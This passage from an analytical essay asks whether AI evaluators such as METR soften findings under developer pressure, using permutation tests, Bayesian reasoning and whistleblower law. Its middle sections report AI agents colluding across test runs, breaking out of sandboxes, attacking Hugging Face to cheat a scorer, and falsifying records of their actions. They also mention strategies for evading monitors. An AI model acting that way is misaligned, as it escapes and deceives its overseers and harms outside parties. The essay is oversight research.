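The calculation has two weaknesses. "Would not be surprised" has no agreed probability, so METR's range might not be meant as a 95% interval. More seriously, an outsider can use only published evidence, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. If Mowshowitz is right that the redacted material made a stronger case, the gap based on all the evidence could be negative, even though the gap based on public evidence is near zero.

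### A before-and-after test

Once each claim has a score, an outsider can test whether an evaluator's wording changed after a dispute about access. The test has four steps.

1. Fix the date of the dispute before reading the reports. The right date is when the evaluator learned of it, which may be weeks before the press did.
2. Match each of the evaluator's reports with a comparison report from about the same time, on a similar question, by an evaluator that the dispute didn't affect. This removes trends that affect everyone, such as harder-to-test models.
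3. Average the gaps for the adverse claims in each report, and subtract the average for its comparison report.
4. Compare the results before and after the date.

The figures below are invented. They cover six reports before a dispute and four after it. Gaps are measured on a ten-point scale, and a negative gap means the evaluator stated adverse findings more weakly, relative to its evidence, than the comparison evaluator did.

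| Period | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.4, −0.2, +0.1, +0.6, −0.5, +0.2 | +0.1 |
| After | −0.7, −0.1, −0.9, −0.3 | −0.5 |

The average fell by 0.6 points. A permutation test shows how often a change this large would arise by chance. If the dispute made no difference, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and any four of the ten reports could have been the later ones. There are 210 ways to choose four reports from ten:

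10! / (4! × 6!) = 210

The outsider calculates the change for all 210. Six of them show a fall of at least 0.6 points, including the real one, and another six show a rise of at least 0.6. The probability is:

(6 + 6) / 210 ≈ 5.7%

This just misses the usual 5% standard. Counting only the falls would give 2.9%, but that would require a firm prediction that disputes make evaluators milder. Disputes might also make an evaluator blunter, because it wants to prove its independence while the public is watching.

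If all four later reports had scored 0.1 lower, the fall would have been 0.7 points, and only 8 of the 210 arrangements (3.8%) would have given a change at least as large in either direction. The six earlier scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, so a shift has to be more than one and a half times the normal variation between reports to be detected. A real shift would need to be about twice that variation to have an 80% chance of being detected.

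Much smaller shifts are detectable with more data. Among the note sections where clinicians changed the certainty of the AI's draft, Zhou and colleagues found an average shift towards uncertainty of 0.23, about a sixth of the standard deviation (1.33). They could detect it because they had 6,568 such sections. Each section was also an edit of an existing text, so differences in the underlying case mattered less than they would between reports on different models.

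Their study also shows why detecting a shift wouldn't reveal its cause. Clinicians in earlier research said that phrases such as "low suspicion" could protect them legally, but a clinician might also hedge because the AI had stated a diagnosis too confidently. Similarly, an evaluator's wording might change after a dispute because the evaluator feared losing access, because the developer used its publication review more aggressively, or because both sides agreed to a narrower study.

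The test also assumes that the ten scores would be interchangeable without the dispute. If the evaluator had been getting more cautious for two years and the comparison evaluator had not, the later reports would score lower anyway. The outsider has to choose one date and one measure in advance, because someone who tries five unrelated dates has a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" result when nothing has changed.

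### Disputes that could supply a date

A brief search of research preprints found no study of hedging in AI evaluators' reports, or of how it changes after a dispute. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that tensions over publication already threaten evaluators' independence, but it cites news reports for this and does not measure changes in wording.

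The table lists the main events since 2025 that could supply a date. The first is a change in terms and might not have involved a dispute. The counts combine METR's list of updates with reports METR published elsewhere.

| Date | Event | Reports counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI required approval of METR's GPT-5 report | METR's evaluations of partners' models, from 2023 | 8 | 4 |
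| August 2025 | Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude | OpenAI's part of the joint testing exercise | 0 | 1 |
| 9 October 2026 | OpenAI announced the dismissal of three safety researchers | METR's reports on OpenAI alone, from August 2025 | 5 | 1 |
| 13 October 2026 | Reuters reported the dispute over publication | METR's reports on any partner, from August 2025 | 11 | 4 |

Splitting the reports at the GPT-5 date leaves a usable number on each side, but METR published its notes on scientific communication the same month, so any increase in caveats could reflect the approach described there. The four later reports also cover the period when METR's time-horizon tests became less reliable, and OpenAI had no right to review one of them, which is about an Anthropic model.

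The October 2026 dispute looks more promising because it was about what evaluators could publish, but it has no clear start date. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators had been negotiating privately before the story appeared, so evaluators in those talks already knew about the disagreement. METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, after the developers' pledges and before the story, so it isn't clear whether that report counts as before or after the dispute began.

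Some of the work on the four later reports was done before the story. METR's research for the Anthropic assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. The stress test of OpenAI's monitoring system took three weeks, and METR published it nine days after the story, so the work must have begun before it. An outsider might still argue that METR chose its final wording after 13 October, but would need dated drafts to show it.

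The earlier and later reports are also different types of documents. The latest model evaluation in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is of Claude Opus 5.5, so there is none from after the dispute to compare with the earlier ones. METR's study of four companies has no later counterpart. A comparison evaluator is also hard to find because the dispute involved both Anthropic and OpenAI, and most other evaluators with similar access work with at least one of them. Mowshowitz dates OpenAI's agreements with four assessors to 16 November, but Apollo's assessment will take four months, so its first reports under those terms may not appear until 2027.

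METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest match. METR published three between October 2025 and May 2026 and two after the Reuters story. Five reviews can be divided into groups of three and two in only ten ways, so even if both later reviews were milder than all three earlier ones, the probability of that happening by chance would be at least 10%. METR would have to publish three more before a complete separation between earlier and later reviews was sure to meet the 5% standard.

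## Checking reports against later incidents

Comparing the wording of reports requires more reports than evaluators have written so far, but a single public incident can reveal something about a model that neither the evaluator nor the developer chose to publish. If an evaluator says a model is unlikely to break out of its test environment and the model does so a month later, the evaluator may have known more about the danger than it said. Anyone can check a report against news coverage in this way, but a candid evaluator could also have called the escape unlikely.

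### Four explanations of a miss

If a report played down a risk that later led to an incident, the evaluator may have softened or withheld a finding. Or it may have missed the problem because its tests were poor or the developer had not given it access to the relevant model. The problem may also have been outside the agreed scope, or the evaluator may have judged the risk correctly and an unlikely event happened anyway.

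Outsiders can check some of these explanations more easily than others. Dates and records of what the evaluator could access can show that it had no chance to see the problem, and a statement of scope can show that it had agreed not to look. Only a long record of estimates can show whether the evaluator was just unlucky. The best evidence of softening would be a draft or private report that states the finding more strongly than the published one, but outsiders rarely obtain these.

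A rare behaviour is also less surprising when a developer runs a model many times. Transformer reports that OpenAI tried GPT-5.6 Sol on a sample of its employees' real coding tasks, and that in about 1 in 400 of them the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. Someone who ran 1,000 similar tasks would have a 92% chance of seeing this at least once, if the tasks were independent. An evaluator could accurately call the behaviour rare even if a developer running tens of thousands of agents would see it often.

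### How far one incident should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a miss. A reader starts with some odds that the evaluator softens its findings, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(miss if the evaluator softens) / P(miss if the evaluator is candid)

Here P(miss) is the chance that, when a serious incident happens, the evaluator's report had played down the risk.

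The following numbers are invented. Suppose the reader first thinks there is a 20% chance that the evaluator softens, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A candid evaluator misses 40% of serious incidents for innocent reasons. An evaluator that softens misses those too, and also tones down a third of the warnings it would otherwise have given:

0.40 + (1/3 × 0.60) = 0.60

The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. One miss therefore raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability from 20% to 27%.

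The change is small because innocent misses are common in this example. If a candid evaluator missed only 5% of incidents, the same amount of softening would produce a miss rate of about 37% and a ratio of 7.3. One miss would then raise the probability of softening to 65%. A miss is much more suspicious if the evaluator had full access and a reliable method, but evaluators of frontier models usually have neither.

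A run of misses has a much larger effect. The table keeps the ratio of 1.5 and treats each incident as independent.

| Incidents in a row that the evaluator had played down | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the evaluator softens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 86% |

If the evaluator had given clear warnings of three of the eight incidents, the combined ratio would be only 2.25 and the probability 36%.

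Misses often share a cause. If a developer never showed the evaluator its internal models, eight misses involving those models would be little more informative than one. A list of incidents also contains only risks that materialised, so an evaluator that overestimates risks as often as it underestimates them will look too mild to anyone who checks only the incidents. The reader therefore needs to count the dangers that the evaluator rated as likely but that never appeared as well. If the evaluator underestimated many risks and overestimated hardly any, that would be fairly good evidence of a bias, though not of its cause.

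### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. They reached parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

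Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

METR found that about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June. About 95% were instances of an internal research model. OpenAI said in its technical report that it had trained this model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities, and that only a small number of its staff used it.

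### What METR had published before the attack

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 15 days before the attack began. The table lists the main warnings and reassurances from both alongside what happened.

| Published before the attack | What happened | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|
| May: agents often cheat on very hard tasks | Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Well |
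| May: agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", and sturdier ones would become more plausible within months | About 1,200 agents cooperated without permission | Right direction, but no forecast of the scale |
| May: agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation | OpenAI began shutting the activity down within a day of investigating an alert on 19 July | Not contradicted |
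| May: agents are weak at stealth and strategy | Agents divided up work and falsified some records of their own actions | Partly |
| June: GPT-5.6 Sol cheats at a record rate and conceals misbehaviour | Sol agents took part in the attack | Well |
| June: OpenAI would probably detect more worrying tendencies | OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not cover these tests | Badly |

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It is debatable whether the July agents fit this definition, since OpenAI had started them itself, but no human had approved their joint project.

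The May report had described the elements of the attack reasonably well. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes the report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task, once the task was hard enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives examples of agents overreaching, including breaking out of isolated test environments and using exploits to reach the internet. METR also found that companies' monitoring varied in quality. A METR researcher at Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though METR concluded that current models would find this very hard.

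METR had not anticipated that agents from separate test runs would mount a large attack on an outside company. Its report focused on what agents could do inside the companies that developed them. The report did flag a risk of "collusion" between AI systems, as the commentary *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes. But a reader in May would probably have concluded that agents were too clumsy for such an attack. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's researcher at Anthropic had collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell them apart.

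That judgment may still have been fair for the models METR tested. Even in July, the falsified records METR found were small tests and easy to spot, and it saw no agent succeed in erasing its records afterwards. But METR could not rule out subtler tampering. The agents were also trying to fool an automated scorer, so their clumsiness is weak evidence about how well they could hide tampering from people.

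The June evaluation is a better candidate for softening. In a report that OpenAI had to approve, METR called the detection of Sol's misbehaviour a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse problems. METR also praised practices including "extensive monitoring of internal deployments". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later disclosed that the company monitored the reasoning of agents in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. METR's praise could have been accurate for the work that OpenAI monitored, but it encouraged readers to trust OpenAI's monitoring beyond that work.

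OpenAI's detection failed, and so did its response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs, and the dates below come from OpenAI. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 26 June, the day METR's evaluation appeared, agents gained administrator access to a service inside OpenAI. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. METR had offered reassurance about detection but had not assessed whether OpenAI would act in time.

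There are good reasons to doubt that METR softened this evaluation. It disclosed that its testing had focused on ability, not alignment, and that a normal pre-release evaluation could not confirm whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because that required deep access to internal systems. METR also reported that OpenAI's incidents included attempts to tell another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, which an evaluator anxious to please OpenAI could easily have left out. The reassurance was at least partly wrong, but limited access explains the error well, so the likelihood ratio is probably below the 1.5 in the invented example.

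A more relevant result was published too late to serve as a warning. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. The institute published its findings on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Late publication has many ordinary causes, but an outsider scoring an evaluator should record when the evaluator obtained each result and when it was published.

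### The model METR had not tested

METR had almost certainly never tested the internal model that drove the attack, though neither METR nor OpenAI has said so outright. METR's May report covered 16 February to 16 March, before OpenAI began the relevant training runs in May and June. For the June evaluation, METR listed access only to versions of Sol.

A conventional pre-release evaluation would not have covered this model, which OpenAI (2026) described on 28 July as a research prototype it had never intended to release. Even the August investigators could not send it prompts, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the attack, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether METR's usual tests would have revealed the danger.

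METR could still have heard about the agents' behaviour without testing the model. Before the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire and told it about some internal incidents. METR's report does not mention agents from separate runs exchanging messages, and the public record does not show whether OpenAI had told METR about this. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI says the leaders who handled its security response in early July did not know about the improvised message board.

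Ajeya Cotra's account also suggests that gaps in the May report came from ignorance rather than withholding. Cotra led that report with Hjalmar Wijk, and both took part in the August investigation. In a personal post that month, Cotra listed five ways in which the attack differed from what they had expected. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, and that press reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other might be garbled. Cotra had also thought that the agents wanted to steal answers, and was surprised that they were willing to sacrifice their own tasks for the group and that they tried to manipulate records.

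Cotra's surprise at finding large-scale cooperation in August suggests that Cotra had not concealed evidence of it in May. Cotra could have exaggerated the surprise, but admitting to five mistakes is awkward for an expert, and the details make the account fairly credible.

It is weaker evidence about the June evaluation. METR limits knowledge of a developer's non-public models to the staff directly involved, so Cotra may not have known everything the June team knew. Cotra could also have been surprised by this attack while privately holding a more pessimistic view of the general risk than METR published.

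A second case might help to establish a pattern. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, a commentary, describes incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked real targets during cyber evaluations. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that the target was real and carried on, while in another an internal model realised this and stopped. But these incidents closely resemble OpenAI's, so an evaluator might have missed both sets for the same reason. The first step would be to find out what any evaluator had published about Anthropic's test environments before the incidents there.

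### Why hindsight distorts the comparison

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was easier to predict than it was. Anyone who reads METR's June evaluation now, knowing about the attack, will notice the sentence about one instance telling another to conceal evidence. In June, that sentence was one detail in a discussion of several kinds of misbehaviour. Hindsight makes the warning seem clearer, and so makes METR's reassurance look more like deliberate understatement.

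*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the event neither conceptually new nor surprising. This is compatible with Cotra's reaction. For years, people had discussed agents that cheat and escape, but few had publicly predicted that hundreds of them would attack another company together in July 2026. Anyone who did expect it can show this only with something they wrote beforehand.

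OpenAI's own review has a similar weakness. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But in reviewing the incident, it had improved a monitor's ability to spot these behaviours. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence about whether monitoring would have caught the next one, or whether METR was right to be reassured in June.

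An outsider could reduce hindsight bias by giving coders the old reports and a list of incidents, some real and some invented. The coders would mark any passage that seemed to warn of each incident. If they found as many warnings of the invented incidents as of the real ones, they would be reading the warnings into the reports. This would work best with obscure incidents, because anyone qualified to read the reports has probably heard of well-known ones like the Hugging Face attack.

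Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that people who give an AI catastrophe a low probability should not be able to predict that the next impressive model will make them much more worried. If they can, they should already be more worried. Similarly, a reader who expected incidents of this kind, and expected evaluators to miss some of them, should not become much more suspicious of METR when one occurs.

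### Claims that no event can contradict

METR wrote in May that it expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase "substantially in the coming months". The July attack seems to support this, but a summer without incidents would not have refuted it, because METR set no deadline and did not define a substantial increase. Its claim that agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation is also hard to refute, because if agents had stayed hidden for a year, METR could have replied that the company was not actively investigating.

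Vague claims can be honest. But softening a claim often makes it vaguer, so the reports that most need checking against later incidents may be the hardest to check. For example, if an evaluator changes "we expect agents to attack an outside company this year" to "risks may increase", the claim becomes milder and later incidents are less likely to contradict it.

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. David Rein, the METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic, found a simple way to make an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic fixed the weakness within a day. If no agent ever exploits that kind of weakness, METR's warning may look exaggerated even though it was useful. A scorer who ignored this would rate evaluators lower for reporting problems that developers fixed than for reporting problems that developers neglected.

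Early warnings may also lead people to stop listening before the danger arrives. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) gives the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether it is safe, and the patient takes it without harm. Someone who warns at every step towards an unknown danger will be wrong each time until the danger arrives. An evaluator might then tone down its next warning for fear of ridicule. That would not be softening as defined here, because access was not the reason.

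### Forecasts that outsiders could score

Outsiders can score a report if the evaluator gives a probability for a defined event by a fixed date. METR's May warning could have included a forecast like this, with an invented probability:

*There is a 15% chance that, by 31 December 2026, one of the four companies will publicly confirm that at least ten of its agents, started in separate runs, gained access to another organisation's private systems without permission.*

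The July attack would have resolved this forecast. That single result would not have proved METR's 15% estimate wrong, but a reader could have added it to METR's forecasting record.

The definition of the event matters as much as the date. *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, a prediction-market question, showed an 18% chance of an event that would directly cause more than two major AI organisations to shift sharply towards alignment work. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", but it would satisfy the question only if the other organisations also changed course because of it. People could disagree about whether they had changed course and why. Counting the compromised organisations would be easier.

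Cotra's August post has a similar difficulty. Cotra predicted that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to run a hidden and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. The deadline is about the end of February 2027, but agents could have that capability by then without any event that shows it. To make the forecast scoreable, Cotra would have to name a test that the agents would pass.

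With enough forecasts, an outsider could look for a consistent bias. Suppose an evaluator publishes 40 forecasts, each giving a 10% chance of a different incident. If the estimates are right and the incidents are independent, about four should occur, and the probability of nine or more is only about 1.5%. Nine incidents would therefore be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. Either softening or poor judgment could explain this, so the outsider would then check whether the errors were larger for developers whose cooperation the evaluator needed.

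METR's fifteen model evaluations could have supplied 40 forecasts if each had included about three. But forecasts about the same model would tend to succeed or fail together, so they would provide less evidence than 40 independent forecasts.

Conditional forecasts would help when developers act on a warning. An evaluator might give a 12% chance of an incident if the company leaves its monitoring unchanged, and 3% if it extends monitoring to every test. Outsiders could score only the forecast whose condition came true, but the evaluator would no longer look alarmist if the developer fixed the problem.

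Outsiders also have to find out what happened, and they may again depend on the developer to tell them. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, but Forlini reports that the company first disclosed the message board at a conference on 5 August. A forecast that agents would communicate without permission by 30 June would have looked wrong to outsiders throughout July, even though it had already come true.

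## Testimony from people who worked on the evaluations

The people who work on an evaluation know what the first draft contained and why it changed. Any of them could tell an outsider, but very few have. Similarly, some OpenAI employees knew in May 2026 that the company's agents were exchanging messages, more than two months before it told the public.

### What insiders know, and how much weight it deserves

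People who worked on an evaluation can compare drafts, such as the versions of METR's Hugging Face report from before and after OpenAI's feedback. The developer's messages can show whether it demanded a change or suggested one, which helps distinguish a redaction from softening. When evaluators censor themselves, there are no such messages, so the only evidence may be an internal comment suggesting that the team drop a finding to avoid trouble, or someone's memory of hearing one.

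Documents written at the time deserve the most weight, because nobody wrote them with the later argument in mind. They can still be misleading, since a leaker might release only one of nine drafts, and a comment such as "let's not pick this fight" doesn't establish whether the writer was worried about losing access or about weak evidence.

People who worked on an evaluation can misremember it, and some have grievances. An account is more credible if it is specific enough for colleagues to contradict, or if the witness loses something by giving it. Testimony is first-hand only for what the witness saw or heard. For example, a tester may know what she wrote about a model's cheating but have to guess why her director cut it.

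Hearsay deserves the least weight, though it can help a journalist decide which documents to look for. Reuters described its two sources as familiar with the publication talks, so they may have taken part or heard about the talks from someone who did.

### FrontierMath

The best-known case of an insider drawing attention to an evaluator's undisclosed terms with a developer is a contractor's forum post from January 2025. The post concerned FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper that day to acknowledge OpenAI's support, but few people noticed.

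About a month later, the contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and that many of the mathematicians who supplied problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access until around the launch of o3. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch said it would check results with a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see, but it had not finished that set.

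The contractor was a good witness to what contributors had been told, but a weaker one to the terms between Epoch and OpenAI. Epoch's reply settled the main facts because Epoch was admitting something against its interest. The dated versions of the paper supported the reply.

Epoch's contract required it to stay silent, and it had not withheld a finding about a model, so this was not self-censorship. But anyone interpreting the 25% score would have wanted to know that the developer already had most of the answers. Epoch also did not obviously go easy on its funder afterwards. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, which OpenAI can't have welcomed, though differences in the model version, the computing power used and the selection of problems could explain the gap.

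### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute that began in October 2026 concerns people on the developer's side of an evaluation. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the news came from a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October, which said the company had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

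On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies. In it, they describe their close links to evaluators. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also worked on that investigation and had been a founding member of Apollo. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, where she co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

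OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) adds that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three but did not disclose specific reasons. The table lists the main disagreements.

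| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | OpenAI told Korbak, orally and not in writing, that this was the reason | OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR |
| The rules on information | OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood | The policies were clear and all three broke them |
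| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes | No public detail |
| The motive | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

The last of OpenAI's positions comes from ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three also deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on OpenAI model designs that would supposedly be harder to monitor. They say such a leak would have undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on those designs. Balesni had shared material outside OpenAI as part of that work. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details first and kept his managers informed. The letter also mentions rumours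 that a board-level memo was shared, an accusation the three say OpenAI never put to them.

Neither side has published the documents that could settle the matter, such as the investigation's findings or the messages to METR. Korbak's statement is first-hand evidence of what OpenAI told him, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI acted, since a company may not give all its reasons in a dismissal meeting. OpenAI's statement comes from the party that made the decision, but it is too general to check. METR presumably has its half of the correspondence and could judge whether Korbak said anything unusual, though its duty of confidentiality may prevent it from publishing an answer.

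The case provides no direct evidence that METR softened or withheld anything. All three worked for the developer. Korbak and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI weakened METR's report or that METR held back, and they call the Hugging Face investigation and OpenAI's work with external auditors that summer among their proudest achievements. This is weak evidence that METR's report omitted nothing important, because Korbak was well placed to know. But he had helped run the collaboration and wanted it to continue, so he also had reason to speak well of it.

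The dismissals may matter more for what evaluators learn in future. An evaluator learns a great deal from employees who answer questions quickly and mention things it didn't know to ask about. If OpenAI's staff now think that talking freely to METR could cost them their jobs, METR will discover fewer problems, even if it publishes every one it finds. In a post that Forlini quotes, Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The letter asks OpenAI to set out how its employees may work with such groups.

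The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending or sharply narrowing its work with METR. OpenAI continued to work with METR, which was one of the four assessors it signed agreements with in November. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI narrowed the work, because no public record shows what it would have offered without the dismissals.

### Former evaluator staff

Former staff of METR, Apollo and the government institutes have said almost nothing publicly about whether their employer softened or withheld findings. METR's admissions of restraint are official statements, and Cotra wrote about transparency while still working there. Balesni, formerly of Apollo, and Wang, formerly of the UK institute, come closest, but their letter is about OpenAI and doesn't discuss how either evaluator edited its reports.

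This silence offers little reassurance. The organisations are young and small, so few people have left, and those who have face several pressures to stay quiet.

Confidentiality agreements are the most obvious obstacle to this testimony. An evaluator's staff learn about unreleased models under terms that can still bind them after they leave. A former employee could still say "we softened the report on that model", but could not support the claim without describing confidential evidence, and a vague accusation is easy to dismiss. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced this problem in June 2024. Their open letter said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about AI risks, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details.

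A non-disparagement agreement goes further and bars even criticism that reveals no secrets. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

People can still be bound by such terms when they join an evaluator. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in a 2024 forum comment that she had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement clause when she left the company. She had since sold her OpenAI equity to reduce any conflict of interest with METR's work, and she understood from legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Nothing suggests that the clause changed a METR report. But METR had been evaluating OpenAI's models since GPT-4, and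 readers of those evaluations had no way to know that the clause existed.

The job market also discourages criticism. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, Balesni moved from an evaluator to a developer, and Wang went from OpenAI to a government institute and back. A tester who publicly accuses a former employer of pleasing a developer might offend two of the few organisations that hire for this work. People who have worked for both an evaluator and a developer are well-informed witnesses because they know how each handles a draft, but they usually still work in the field, so they face the same risk.

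Anonymity offers little protection in such small teams. If a draft of METR's Hugging Face report had leaked, for example, METR and OpenAI would have had only a few people to suspect.

### Whistleblower laws

Legislators have started to protect people who report dangers from AI, but they wrote most of the new rules for developers' employees. The table compares the main rules.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover an evaluator's employee? |
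|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry who report a suspected breach of the law | Yes, for breaches of the law |
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal government employees | Only at a federal institute |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI employees, plus contractors in a 2026 version | Unclear |
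| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers, among others | Possibly |

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, forbids frontier developers to punish "covered employees" for certain disclosures or to make contracts that prevent those disclosures. Under section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, as published on FindLaw, employees may disclose to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The disclosure must concern a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". To meet that definition, also on FindLaw, a risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

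METR is not on the list of recipients, so this section would probably not protect a conversation with METR in itself, whoever is right about the facts of Korbak's dismissal. It would have protected him if he had taken the same concern to the Attorney General and the concern had been serious enough. In court, once an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

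*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, finds that the law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, either for making reports or for helping a government investigation. The law also excludes contractors, whom developers often use for safety testing, and does not explicitly protect public disclosure. The state can fine an employer $10,000 per violation of these protections, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, though an employee can also sue for damages.

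An evaluator's employee in California could still use the general law in some cases. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A tester who knew from private evidence that such a statement was misleading could probably report it to the Attorney General, and the evaluator could not lawfully retaliate. But the developer could refuse the evaluator access next time. And if the problem is that the evaluator's own report is too mild, there may be no breach of the law to report.

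No general US federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only by government employees, while private-sector protections mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI employees. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly identical protections and also cover contractors. Both were still proposals in August 2026. Even the amendment might not protect staff of an evaluator that works without a fee, depending on how Congress and the courts define a contractor.

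EU law covers the widest range of people. According to the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Whistleblowing Directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, and covers violations of the AI Act from August 2026, although some member states may be slow to apply this. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the starting date as 2 August. Before then, people who reported AI Act violations had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

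People who work with AI providers can report possible violations through a secure tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, says the EU whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation only if their contract is governed by EU law. Most of METR's staff probably don't meet that condition. Someone at a European evaluator might, but they would still need to report a breach the directive covers, and agreeing to milder wording in a report is unlikely to breach the AI Act.

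All of these laws also send disclosures mainly to authorities or managers. A regulator might act on a tester's disclosure without publishing it, leaving readers of the original report unaware of it.

### Asking everyone without exposing anyone

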